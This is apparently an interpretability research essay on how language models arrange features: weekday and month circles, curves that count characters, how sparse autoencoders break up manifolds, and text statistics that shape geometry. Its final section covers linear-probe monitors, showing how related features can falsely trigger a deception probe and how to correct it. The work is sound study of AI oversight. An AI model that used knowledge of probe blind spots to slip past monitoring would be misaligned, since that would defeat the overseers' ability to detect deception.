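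The order of the days is much stronger evidence than their closeness. Seven points can go round a circle in 360 orders, and twelve points in about 20 million, if we ignore the starting point and the direction of travel. So the calendar order is unlikely to occur by chance if we choose the plane without using the labels. If we use the labels, we can map any seven linearly independent vectors, even random ones, onto a perfect calendar circle.

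One could try to save the simple account by adding a list of correlations between features. A later review of the post objected that the full set of correlations already contains nearly everything that needs explaining. For example, a complete table of overlaps determines the directions up to a rotation of the whole space.

Mendel also warned against treating the success of SAEs as evidence that models compute with single directions. In any space where similar sentences are close together, sentences about boats will form a cluster, and an SAE could find that cluster even if the model doesn't use a separate boat feature in its computation.

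### Features with more than one dimension

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) keeps superposition but allows a feature to have several dimensions. An activation is then a sum of a few features, each in its own small subspace, and the subspaces are nearly perpendicular. The weekday circle counts as one two-dimensional feature.

Engels and colleagues require a multi-dimensional feature to be irreducible, so that not just any collection of features counts as one. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two statistically independent parts, as might be possible for latitude and longitude. It is also reducible if it is a mixture of cases that never occur together, such as dog breeds with one direction each, and one of those cases takes up fewer dimensions than the whole feature.

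This is a good answer to the objection that weekday directions overlap, but only a partial answer to Mendel. The theory allows any arrangement within the plane, so the calendar order must come from something else, such as the statistics of the training text. The theory also doesn't explain why separate but related features, such as those for San Francisco landmarks, lie close together.

To search for such features, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE entries by cosine similarity. They then rebuilt each activation from one group's entries alone and looked at the principal components of the rebuilt activations. An SAE should cover a circle with many entries, each similar to its neighbours, so one group should contain most of those entries.

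Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the groups for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a combined score for irreducibility. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components because the first tracked how strongly the group was active, which made the full shape closer to a cone.

The score doesn't show whether the circle is continuous. Part of the score is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line. This share was 48% for the weekdays in GPT-2, but it would be about 22% for points spread evenly around a circle. Variation in strength could explain some of the difference, but so could clumping around individual days. If each day's points lay on a perfectly thin ray, the feature would be reducible under the exact definition, because we could rotate the plane to put Monday alone on one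 axis.

### Models use the circle, but not always for circular arithmetic

To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered 8 and 10, which is about chance, so finding a circle in a model's activations does not show that the model can calculate with it.

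They then fitted a probe that mapped the top five principal components of the activation at the starting day to a position on a circle. They moved that position to a different day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from the other day, so two dimensions were enough to set the model's starting day.

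The plane from the SAE search worked nearly as well. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the target answer's score exceeded the original answer's by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for the fitted probe. When Engels and colleagues applied both layer 8 probes to layer 6, the SAE version still gave a difference of 2.32, while the fitted probe had almost no effect. This result makes it less likely that the circle was an artefact of fitting a probe to seven labels.

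*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds in base 10, using the same 28 neurons for weekdays, months and ordinary sums. This is compatible with the earlier result. Moving the activation around the circle changes which day the model reads, and the model then does the addition in base 10 rather than by rotating around the circle.

### Whether positions between weekdays mean anything

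If the weekday circle is one continuous variable, a point between Monday and Tuesday should mean something like late on Monday. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" moved towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) also reported that steering along curves fitted through activations changed behaviour smoothly, while steering in a straight line made it jump from one endpoint to the other.

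In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the gaps between days on the circle represent time of day, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the weekday activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation up to halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed the predicted hour by one to two hours, so the model mostly represents time of day outside the circle.

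When a prompt gave two days equal weight, the activation stayed near one day's angle and moved 21% to 27% closer to the centre, so this uncertainty didn't fill the gaps between days either.

Gupta and colleagues also found that the smooth behaviour depends on which layer they steer. Close to the output, the remaining layers turn a change in the activation fairly directly into a change in word scores, so moving the activation gradually changes the scores gradually. When they steered at layer 2 instead, behaviour changed little near each day and quickly between days.

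These results favour describing the weekday circle as seven discrete states rather than one continuous variable. The sensitivity measurement is the weakest evidence, because the scores for weekday words caused much of the pattern and it isn't certain that low sensitivity marks the activations a model normally produces. Weekdays are also inherently discrete, so the result may not apply to colour or temperature.

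### A curve that counts characters

Character count is a better candidate for a continuous variable. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model, breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although its input is tokens of varying length.

The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of its variance. Replacing one count's average with another's within those six dimensions was enough to change where the model broke the line. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a probe's success doesn't show that the model represents a quantity along a straight line.

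The curve helps because the model must tell nearby counts apart without using very long vectors. On a straight line starting at zero, 150 counts spaced one unit apart need a vector 150 units long. A circle with the same spacing has a radius of only 24. We can shorten the vectors further by adding dimensions in which the curve oscillates faster, as in this simplified closed curve:

$$v(t)=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}\left(1,\ \sqrt2\cos t,\ \sqrt2\sin t,\ \sqrt2\cos 2t,\ \sqrt2\sin 2t\right)$$

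Every point is 1 unit from the origin, but neighbours are 41% further apart than on a circle of radius 1, so vectors 17 units long are enough. Adding even faster oscillations increases the spacing roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions. With 150 dimensions, every count could have its own perpendicular direction, but that would use far more of the space.

The overlap between two points a distance s apart on this curve is

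$$v(t)\cdot v(t+s)=\frac{1+2\cos s+2\cos 2s}{5}$$

The overlap falls from 1 to −0.25 at about 104 degrees, then rises to 0.2 on the opposite side. Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of pattern, which they call ringing, in the real curve. Nearby counts had positive overlaps, more distant ones negative, and still more distant ones positive again. This pattern follows from fitting an ordered variable into a few dimensions, though among dictionary entries it could look like random interference.

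The curve also makes it easy to compare the current count with the line width. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that count i lines up with a line width slightly larger than i. The inner product is then largest when the line is nearly full. With two straight-line representations, the inner product would multiply the count by the width, so it would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line. Several heads use different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of the space left.

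The model then compares the space left with the length of the next word. It represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real activations, this boundary predicted line breaks with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### What a dictionary does to a curve

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the curve through ten dictionary entries. Each was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and about two were active at a time. Together the ten reconstructed the curve well, but no single entry represented the count.

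*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways an SAE can represent a curve or surface (a manifold). In compact capture, a few entries span the subspace that contains the curve, and the same entries are active at every point. In shattering, each entry covers its own small section. In dilution, many entries cover overlapping sections of different sizes.

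They trained five SAE designs on Llama-3.1-8B and mostly found dilution. Reconstructing a curve took many more entries than the number of dimensions it occupied. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a shorter account of the same work, gives the example of a temperature curve, with one entry for cold weather at one end and another for extreme heat at the other.

The sparsity penalty helps explain why SAEs divide a curve this way. Suppose n entries are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, and the SAE rebuilds each point from its two nearest entries. The average total strength it needs is

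$$\frac{n}{\pi}\tan\frac{\pi}{n}$$

The penalty falls from 1.27 with four dictionary entries to 1.05 with eight and 1.006 with 24, although all three dictionaries could reconstruct the circle perfectly. With 24 entries, neighbours overlap by 0.97 and could easily look like a tight cluster of related features.

However, the clustering test based on average overlap can miss this circle. Positive and negative overlaps between the 24 directions nearly cancel, so the average is −0.04. The mean squared overlap is 0.48, compared with 0.0013 for random directions in 768 dimensions, so it makes sense to calculate both.

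*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) asks whether an SAE might use most of its dictionary for a few common curves. In its model, the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and the loss on a manifold with n dictionary entries is proportional to 1/n^β. If β is smaller than α, adding entries for a common manifold can reduce the loss more than learning rare features. In one simulation with a single such manifold, an SAE with 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

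It isn't clear that this happens in practice. When points on a synthetic manifold also varied in distance from the centre, as they do in the weekday cone, the SAEs stopped benefiting from more entries after about two per dimension. This is probably because a ReLU entry responds to everything on one side of a flat boundary. Such a boundary can cut off a short arc when all the points are equally far from the centre, but it can't select the same narrow range of angles at every distance.

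Michaud and colleagues also measured how quickly activation frequencies fell in two Gemma Scope dictionaries and found exponents of 0.57 and 0.74. They took these as estimates of α, but the exponent in their formula is 1+α, so α would be negative and the problem would disappear over that range. This is only weak reassurance, because entry frequencies may differ from feature frequencies. Gurnee and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the character-count curve into similar ranges.

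### Each SAE design favours certain shapes

How an SAE breaks up a curve also depends on the rule that selects its active entries. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) showed in *Projecting Assumptions* that common designs rest on different assumptions about how concepts are arranged. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs work best when a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest. TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of entries active, work best when concepts differ in angle and all need the same number of dimensions.

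They tested this with artificial clusters of points in a plane. For a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, the best ReLU and JumpReLU entries had an F1 score of 1, meaning no misses and no false alarms. For a cluster closer to the centre that no flat boundary could separate, their scores stayed below about 0.5. In a second experiment, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when its number of active entries exceeded the cluster's dimension, while the other designs could adjust that number.

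Hindupur and colleagues then built an SAE called SpaDE, which activates entries according to their distance from the input. It separated both clusters in the plane perfectly. But they had designed it for these properties, and it too makes an assumption, that concepts are separated by distance. The experiments are good evidence that the choice of SAE affects which concepts we find, but weaker evidence that SpaDE is the best choice for language models.

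If a circle or a cluster appears with only one design, the shape may partly reflect that design. The evidence is much more convincing if the shape appears with two designs that make different assumptions, or directly in the averaged activations.

### How to tell one variable from several features

A group of overlapping directions may represent several related features, a set of discrete values, or one continuous variable. We can distinguish these cases by looking at the activations as well as the directions.

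The first step is to find the group. Cosine similarity can miss entries for distant parts of a curve, so we should also look for entries whose activity is related. Bhalla and colleagues did this with an Ising model, which estimates how strongly two entries promote or suppress each other's activity after accounting for all the others. It separated entries for colours, days and temperature much better than cosine similarity. However, that comparison used only three entries for each concept, so I would not rely on either method alone.

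Next, we can rebuild the activations from the group's entries and plot their main components without using labels. If the values seem to have an order, we can fit a curve to some of them and test whether it predicts where the others fall. For example, a curve fitted to even-numbered years should predict the odd-numbered ones. Repeating this with random groups of the same size shows how often an apparent order arises by chance.

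The next step is to check whether ordinary text produces activations between the known values. Context can make the gaps between values look filled when they aren't. Gupta and colleagues found that activations for the same weekday in web text were scattered by 0.65 times the circle's radius, enough to blur neighbouring days together. They replaced the weekday in each passage with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. Most of the scatter had come from contexts that moved all seven days together, so it fell to 0.23 times the radius, leaving seven separate clusters.

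A final test is to steer between two values in an early layer and measure the model's behaviour. For a continuous variable, an intermediate position should produce an intermediate value. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), for example, tried to move the mean of a model's normally distributed predictions from 300 to 500. Steering along the curve moved the mean and kept the spread close to 100, while steering in a straight line made the distribution much wider.

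| Test | Several related features | Discrete values | One continuous variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of the entries | Several can be active in any combination | Mostly the entries for one value | Neighbouring entries, over overlapping ranges |
| Values left out of the fit | No order to predict them from | May fit the order | Fall on the curve between their neighbours |
| Ordinary inputs between known values | Mixtures of features | Few after removing the effect of context | Common |
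| Steering halfway in an early layer | A mixture of both effects | Little change, then a sudden switch | An intermediate value |

These tests can disagree, especially when a variable has several parts. In the dictionaries that Bhalla and colleagues trained, some entries for years responded to the decade, while others responded to the last digit and so were active once every ten years. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) likewise found many entries that were selective for numeric magnitude, but none whose activity rose or fell steadily with it. A single curve is probably too simple a description in such cases.

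### Mixtures of landmarks

Fel and colleagues propose another alternative to single directions, based on their work with the image model DINOv2. In their Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, the model has several sets of landmark points, called archetypes. Each activation is a sum of weighted averages of archetypes, with one average from each of a few sets. A patch showing a rabbit might combine a position among animals, one among colours and one among textures. The weights in each set are nonnegative and add up to 1, so each average lies inside a polytope with archetypes at its corners. The hypothesis is named after the Minkowski sum, which is the shape made by adding every point of one shape to every point of another.

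A concept is then a point or a region instead of a direction, which would change what we expect from steering. Moving an activation towards the rabbit archetype should make it more rabbit-like until it reaches the archetype. Moving it further should take it away from anything the model normally represents.

The way attention works gives the hypothesis some support. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the input's tokens, and the layer adds the heads' outputs together. But those vectors change with every image, so the mechanism only guarantees mixtures of vectors from a single image. It doesn't show that the model reuses the same archetypes across images.

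Fel and colleagues offer three pieces of preliminary evidence. Ten archetypes per image were enough to reconstruct its tokens as accurately as the SAE did. The archetypes also fell into groups that were active together. Straight lines between tokens quickly left the region where real activations lie, while paths through neighbouring tokens stayed close to it.

The reconstruction result is less surprising than it sounds because the method fits new archetypes to each image, while the SAE uses one dictionary for all images. Ten archetypes span at most nine dimensions around their average, so nine principal components would reconstruct the same tokens at least as well. A better test would measure how much accuracy the archetypes lose compared with those components.

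The result for paths may even count against the simplest version of the hypothesis. A sum of convex shapes is itself convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The hypothesis can still explain the result if different tokens use different sets of archetypes, or if real activations fill only part of the shape. Paths through neighbouring tokens stay close to the data under almost any hypothesis, because they consist of short steps between real activations.

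We also can't, in general, recover the separate polytopes from their sum. For example, a regular hexagon is both the sum of two opposite triangles and the sum of three line segments. Activations that filled a hexagon would therefore fit two concepts with three alternatives each as well as they would fit three concepts with two alternatives each. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to decide between such explanations.

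## Find out why the structure is there

A model's representations of the months can form a circle for several reasons. Neighbouring months may occur together in the training text, or calculations with dates may require each month's position in the year. To tell these reasons apart, researchers train small networks whose data and task they control, then look for the same patterns in larger models.

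### Correlated features in the toy model

Elhage and colleagues changed their toy model's data so that some features always appeared together, as fur, ears and eyes do in pictures of animals. When the features in such a bundle were active, their strengths varied independently. If there was enough room, training kept the features of a bundle at right angles to one another. With less room it placed them side by side, and with even less it merged them into a single direction. Features that never occurred together tended to end up opposite each other.

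We can see why from two features that must share one dimension. Suppose they are always active together, with independent strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. If both point the same way, with a squared length of 1/2, each feature's output is the average of the two strengths, and the total squared error averages 0.083. If they point opposite ways, they partly cancel, and with equal lengths and no bias the error averages at least 0.29, only slightly less than the 0.33 from ignoring one feature completely. But if the two features never occur together, opposite directions cause no error, because the ReLU sets the absent feature's negative output to zero.

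The shared direction is the first principal component of the pair, (a + b)/√2. It keeps the combined strength of the two features but loses the difference between them. Elhage and colleagues also trained a network to represent three correlated pairs of features in a plane. When the features were very sparse, they formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became denser, each pair gradually merged, until the network did the same thing as principal component analysis.

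In another experiment, two bundles of three features shared three dimensions. The networks often arranged the features as an octahedron, with one feature from each bundle at opposite ends of every axis. Features from the same bundle were therefore at right angles, and the features opposite each other were uncorrelated. Correlation determined this arrangement, but a test for higher overlap between correlated features would have found none.

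### Why overlap can help reconstruction

In those experiments, the features in an active bundle had independent strengths, so overlap mixed values that the network had to keep separate. Features that only record whether a word is present have a fixed strength when active, and one can be evidence for another, as "December" is for "Christmas". Prieto and colleagues show that overlap between such features can help a network read them more accurately.

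Their argument starts with a linear autoencoder, x′ = WᵀWx, where x lists the strengths of F features, measured from their averages, and W has d dimensions. Suppose the features are so strongly correlated that x always lies in some d-dimensional subspace, which means that its covariance matrix has rank d or less. The best choice of W makes P = WᵀW the projection onto that subspace. A projection leaves points in its subspace unchanged, so Px = x. Writing out row i and rearranging gives

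$$\sum_{j\neq i} P_{ij}\,x_j = (1-P_{ii})\,x_i$$

The left-hand side is the interference with feature i, and Pᵢᵢ is the squared length of its vector. Interference therefore supplies exactly the part of the signal that the feature's own vector leaves out. For example, if two words always occur together, their vectors can share one dimension, each with a squared length of 1/2, so that each word gets half its reading from itself and half from the other.

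This arrangement also needs smaller weights. A projection onto d dimensions has d eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, and the squared entries of W add up to the trace of P:

$$\lVert W\rVert^2=\operatorname{tr}(P)=d$$

A network that instead relies on the ReLU to filter out interference needs a vector of length about 1 for every feature, so its squared weights add up to about F. Weight decay penalises this sum, so it favours the shared solution, especially when F is much larger than d. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the average squared length in the shared solution is 0.1, so a typical feature that appeared alone would come out at only a tenth of its true strength.

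Real covariance matrices are only approximately low-rank. The variation outside the main d components produces some false readings, and a ReLU with a negative bias can remove many of them.

### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

Prieto and colleagues tested this on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They trained autoencoders with the same design as the toy model on about 1.6 million of these inputs.

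In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the vectors for the months formed a circle in calendar order. Prieto and colleagues found the same circle when they applied principal component analysis directly to the word lists, so the order was already in the data. A linear readout of the network's activations recovered the months with an R² of 0.98.

That R² is weaker evidence of helpful interference than it may seem, because a linear readout also works well for words that have a dimension almost to themselves. The same problem affects Prieto and colleagues' count in a network with 800 dimensions. Using a threshold of 0.5, they found 522 words in linear superposition, meaning a linear readout could recover them although their vectors overlapped with others, and another 4,073 that needed a nonlinear readout. But the 522 were the most frequent words, and 800 dimensions would be enough to store each of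 them nearly separately.

The word "Beatles" is better evidence. The network hardly reconstructed it when it appeared alone in the input, but in real passages the word's R² was above 0.5. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contained the word. Related words raised the reading for "Beatles", and when they appeared without it, the bias and ReLU suppressed most of the false signal. "Christmas" gave a reading of only 0.2 on its own, and context again helped in 81% of samples. The network partly reconstructs such words from the words around them, so it can fail to reconstruct them in an unusual passage.

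How much structure appears depends on how many dimensions the network has. Prieto and colleagues showed this with artificial data in which each of the 12 months tended to occur with its neighbours. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the months in a circle. With six to ten, it formed antipodal pairs, and with 12 it put every month at right angles to the others. In the Wikipedia networks, the months lost their order at a smaller network size than the first ten Roman numerals did, probably because months are more common and training gives common words more capacity.

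Weight decay had the predicted effect too. On UMAP maps, words clustered by topic in a network with 200 dimensions and more loosely in one with 800. When Prieto and colleagues added weight decay at 800 dimensions, the tighter clusters returned. Such maps can mislead, so overlaps within and between topics would have been a better measure. Even words that the network reconstructed poorly, with an R² below 0.3, appeared among related words on the maps. Finding a feature's direction near those of related features is therefore not evidence that the model represents the feature accurately.

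These networks only had to reproduce their input, whereas a language model has to predict the next token. Prieto and colleagues also found the month circle and the clusters in a small transformer, but they had trained it to list the words that had appeared so far, which is nearly the same task as reproducing the input.

### Structure without correlated inputs

Co-occurrence can't explain every map or circle. Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features, which indicate whether something is present, from value-coding features, which give a quantity such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle. Moving further along a presence-coding direction makes the feature stronger, whereas moving further along a value-coding direction changes the value and can give an impossible one, such as a cosine of 2. If a model stores latitude and longitude along two directions, plotting cities along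 them produces a map, whether or not the model uses superposition.

To test this, Prieto and colleagues trained a network to name the compass direction from one US city to another, using pairs from a list of 1,000 cities. Each pair appeared only once, so no two cities occurred together more often than any others. A linear probe fitted to some of the cities still predicted the coordinates of the rest with an R² of 0.98. A second network learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Networks trained on this task are known to place the numbers on circles.

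They then either kept only the value-coding directions, replacing more than 90% of the dimensions with their averages, or removed only those directions.

| Directions kept | Accuracy on city directions | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|---|
| All | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding ones | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| All except the value-coding ones | 22.4% | 3.1% |

The networks clearly used these values to find their answers. But the cities were still somewhat related, because two neighbouring cities lie in the same direction from most other places. The correct answers alone therefore push their vectors together. Inputs can have similar roles in a task without ever occurring together.

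The structure of months and weekdays in a language model could come from how the names occur together in text, or from its use in answering questions about dates. GPT-2 has a weekday circle even though it can't do weekday arithmetic, which suggests that text statistics can be enough to produce one.

### When different training runs agree

If the data or the task determines the arrangement, training again from different random weights should produce the same overlaps. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) tested this in small classifiers. Each network received evidence for up to 90 classes, compressed it into 30 or fewer dimensions, and had to pick the class with the most evidence.

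Stevinson and colleagues compared three kinds of input. In the first, all the evidence was independent. In the second, classes came in pairs that were active together. In the third, the classes had a circular order, and neighbours tended to be active together. For each kind, they trained ten networks and calculated the correlation between the overlap tables of every pair of networks.

With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the average agreement was 0.17 for independent inputs, 0.25 for pairs and 0.80 for the circular order. Unrelated arrangements would have an agreement of about 0, so it is unclear why the networks with independent inputs agreed at all. The rise to 0.80 is still strong evidence that correlations in the data can determine the geometry.

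But agreement between runs doesn't show whether correlated features move together or apart. Stevinson and colleagues explain their results by interference avoidance, in which features that are often active together end up in directions where they interfere least. For instance, paired classes ended up at right angles. This is nearly the opposite of the helpful interference in the Wikipedia networks, although the two papers share several authors.

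The difference probably comes from the tasks. The classifier has to determine which of two active classes has more evidence, and any overlap makes that comparison less accurate. The Wikipedia autoencoder only has to reconstruct which words are present, and the presence of one word is evidence for another. A language model does some of both, so we can't assume either result applies to all of its features.

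Stevinson and colleagues also trained image classifiers on four datasets, and the overlaps between class vectors were similar across runs, with agreement of 0.80 to 0.99. Each image has only one label, so no two classes ever occur together. Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, had similar vectors, and Stevinson and colleagues suggest that this reflects how often the network confuses them. When they started from a model already trained on millions of images, accuracy on a ten-class dataset was close to 100%, and the class vectors were about equally spaced, in an order that varied between runs. This fits their explanation, although the earlier training changed many things besides the number of mistakes.

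### What word statistics predict

Two papers from 2026 predict the shape of a group of features from text statistics alone. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often words i and j occur near each other, compared with chance:

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur close together, and Pᵢ is the probability of word i. M is 0 when the two words occur together as often as they would by chance. Earlier work had shown that word2vec and similar methods learn vectors whose inner products approximate M, using its largest eigenvalues.

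In English text, how often two months occur together depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. January and February have about the same value of M as November and December. Each row of the table for the 12 months is therefore the row above shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of any such table are sines and cosines. They come in pairs with equal eigenvalues λ, so month t has the coordinates

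$$\sqrt{\lambda_1}\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi t}{12},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi t}{12}\right),\quad \sqrt{\lambda_2}\left(\cos\tfrac{4\pi t}{12},\ \sin\tfrac{4\pi t}{12}\right),\ \dots$$

up to a constant factor. The first pair places the months on a circle, and each later pair adds a faster ripple. If M falls exponentially with the time between months, the radius of the nth circle is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}$$

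where σ measures how slowly M falls, in units of half a year. When σ is large, the second circle has about half the radius of the first, so the main circle stands out. When σ is close to 0, each month is associated only with itself. All the circles then have the same radius, and the months are nearly at right angles.

The same reasoning predicts a rippled open curve for historical years and a distorted map for American states. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of larger language models.

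In their most informative experiment, they removed the supposed cause by deleting every entry of M that linked one month to another. They then calculated vectors in 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months (excluding May, which is also an ordinary verb) still formed a circle in the right order, and their overlaps even came close to the deleted values.

Other words had supplied the missing information. "Ski" occurs more with December and "beach" more with August, so each month occurs with a distinctive set of words. A handful of such seasonal words was enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The eigenvalues for the time of year grow with the number of seasonal words, while the deleted block is always 12 by 12, so the effect of deleting it becomes negligible when there are many such words.

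Karkada and colleagues proved their results only for word vectors. A language model's activations also depend on context. For example, the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer when the prompt made clear that "May" meant the month. Karkada and colleagues also left hierarchies unexplained, but two of them, Nava and Wyart, have since begun to derive hierarchies from co-occurrence.

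Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the theory to other symmetries in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. They first repeated the test on months. The predicted and actual positions had an average cosine of 0.96. Shuffling the month labels still gave 0.35, because the comparison allows the prediction to be rotated to fit, so the baseline for such a test is the score with shuffled labels rather than zero.

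They then analysed the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. How often two chords occurred near each other changed little when both were moved to another key or mirrored so that major became minor. A table with exactly those symmetries explained 82% of the variation in M, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close. The theory uses this symmetry to predict the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement in music theory in which C lies between F and G. The chord vectors matched the prediction with an average cosine of 0.98.

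Their evidence from a large language model is less clear. In activations from Mistral Large 2, the vectors for 188 stars and constellations matched their positions in the sky with an average cosine of 0.92, compared with 0.12 for shuffled objects. Storan and colleagues found a weaker match, 0.55 compared with 0.22, in word statistics from four guides to stargazing. However, they had chosen these guides from 24 astronomy books because the guides' word statistics followed positions in the sky. A much larger sample of Wikipedia showed no such pattern. The language model's prompts were also about closeness in the sky, so the model may have been computing positions as values. The statistical explanation is therefore much better supported for months and chords than for stars.

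### The weak link in DINOv2

If features that occur together share directions, entries that are often active together should overlap more. In the DINOv2 dictionary, the correlation between joint activity and overlap was only 0.28, and part of that may come from the way linear reconstruction works. Fel and colleagues also looked for groups of entries that are active together, but the eigenvalues of the joint activity matrix fell smoothly, without the gaps that separate groups would produce. They concluded that joint activity influences the geometry but is not the main organising principle.

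Their result counts against the simplest rule, that overlap rises in proportion to joint activity. It is weaker evidence against co-occurrence as a cause, for several reasons.

Most pairs of entries are unrelated, and their chance overlaps hide a small effect. Suppose joint activity determined one part of every overlap and the rest was random, with the standard deviation of 0.036 expected in 768 dimensions. A correlation of 0.28 would then mean that the part determined by joint activity had a standard deviation of about 0.011. An effect that small could still organise the whole dictionary, as with the lobes in Gemma-2-2B.

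Fel and colleagues also measured raw joint activity, which is high for any two entries that are often or strongly active, even if the two are independent. Three of their entries, which indicate position in the image, were active throughout the dataset. A measure that corrects for each entry's own activity, such as the phi coefficient, might show a closer link.

The SAE may also hide the link. It could use only about eight entries for each image patch. When two entries have nearly the same direction, either can represent the same part of the activation, so the SAE will often use one and leave out the other. The two would then have a high overlap but rarely be active together, even if the underlying features often occur together.

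The experiment with deleted months suggests that this matters. Months kept their overlaps without any direct co-occurrence because they shared a pattern of association with other words. Two DINOv2 entries could likewise be related because both appear near grass and fences, even if they are never active in the same patch. Conversely, correlated features in the toy model had no overlap when there was room to separate them.

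A fairer test would describe each entry by its associations with all the other entries across whole images, corrected for frequency. We could then check whether entries with similar associations overlap more than shuffled ones, ignoring the joint activity of the pair itself. If the link remained weak, that would be much better evidence that something else, such as visual similarity or DINOv2's training objective, shapes the geometry.

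### Causes and the tests that separate them

Several causes can act on the same group of features, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others. Most of the tests below involve retraining, which is practical only for small models. In a model that is already trained, we can still remove or keep particular directions, compare overlaps with shared associations, and use the controls for uneven activations.

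| Possible cause | Test | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| An accident of one training run | Retrain from different random weights and correlate the tables of overlaps | Little more agreement than for independent features |
| Direct co-occurrence | Delete the cases in which the features occur together, then retrain | The structure disappears |
| A shared context, such as the season | Make the same deletion, then also remove other words that depend on that context | The structure survives the first step but not the second |
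| Too little room, or weight decay | Retrain with more dimensions or less weight decay | Related features move towards right angles |
| Values that the task requires | Train on inputs that don't occur together, then remove the value-coding directions | The structure still forms, and removing it ruins accuracy |
| Confusion between similar classes | Train until the model rarely confuses them | Spacing evens out and the order varies between runs |
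| Uneven activations or SAE training | Compare with random directions of the same covariance and with an SAE for an untrained copy | The controls show similar structure |

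## Judge a monitor when features are not random

Someone who monitors a model with a linear probe needs to know how often other features will falsely trigger the probe. If feature directions were random, we could predict this rate from the number of dimensions, the number of active features and the threshold. But if related features overlap, a probe can be almost perfect on ordinary text and still fail on text about related topics.

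### What random directions predict

Suppose a probe points along the direction of its target feature in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The target is absent, and 50 other features are active at strength 1. Each adds its overlap with the probe to the reading. Random overlaps have a standard deviation of 1/64, and independent ones partly cancel, so the total interference has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{50}{4096}}\approx 0.11$$

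The probe should read 1 when the target is present at full strength and 0 when it is absent, so we set the threshold at 0.5. A false alarm then requires interference 4.5 standard deviations above zero, which happens about 3 times in a million.

Now suppose three of the 50 active features are related to the target, and each overlaps with the probe by 0.1. They raise the average reading to 0.3, and the other 47 features push the reading past the threshold about 3% of the time. If each of the three overlaps is 0.2 instead, the average reading is 0.6 and most such inputs cause a false alarm.

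| Related features active | Overlap of each with the probe | Average reading | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | random | 0 | 3 in a million |
| Three | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3% |
| Three | 0.2 | 0.6 | 82% |

These errors are concentrated in related contexts. The neighbours of a deception feature might include fiction, accusation and sarcasm, and a review of a spy novel could activate all three without being deceptive. If 1% of inputs are like this, and each neighbour has an overlap of 0.2 with the deception feature, the overall false-alarm rate is only 0.8%, but nearly all the false alarms come from that 1%.

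The AUROC, a common summary score, would also hide the problem. It is the probability that a random input with the property scores higher than a random input without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In this example it would be above 0.9999.

A linear probe can still be useful when features overlap. If the three neighbours are perpendicular to one another, we can tilt the probe until it is perpendicular to all of them, then rescale it so that it still reads 1 for the target. This increases the remaining interference by about 7%, but false alarms fall from 82% to about 6 in a million. Training will produce this probe only if the examples include the neighbours without the target.

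### Find the features that raise the score

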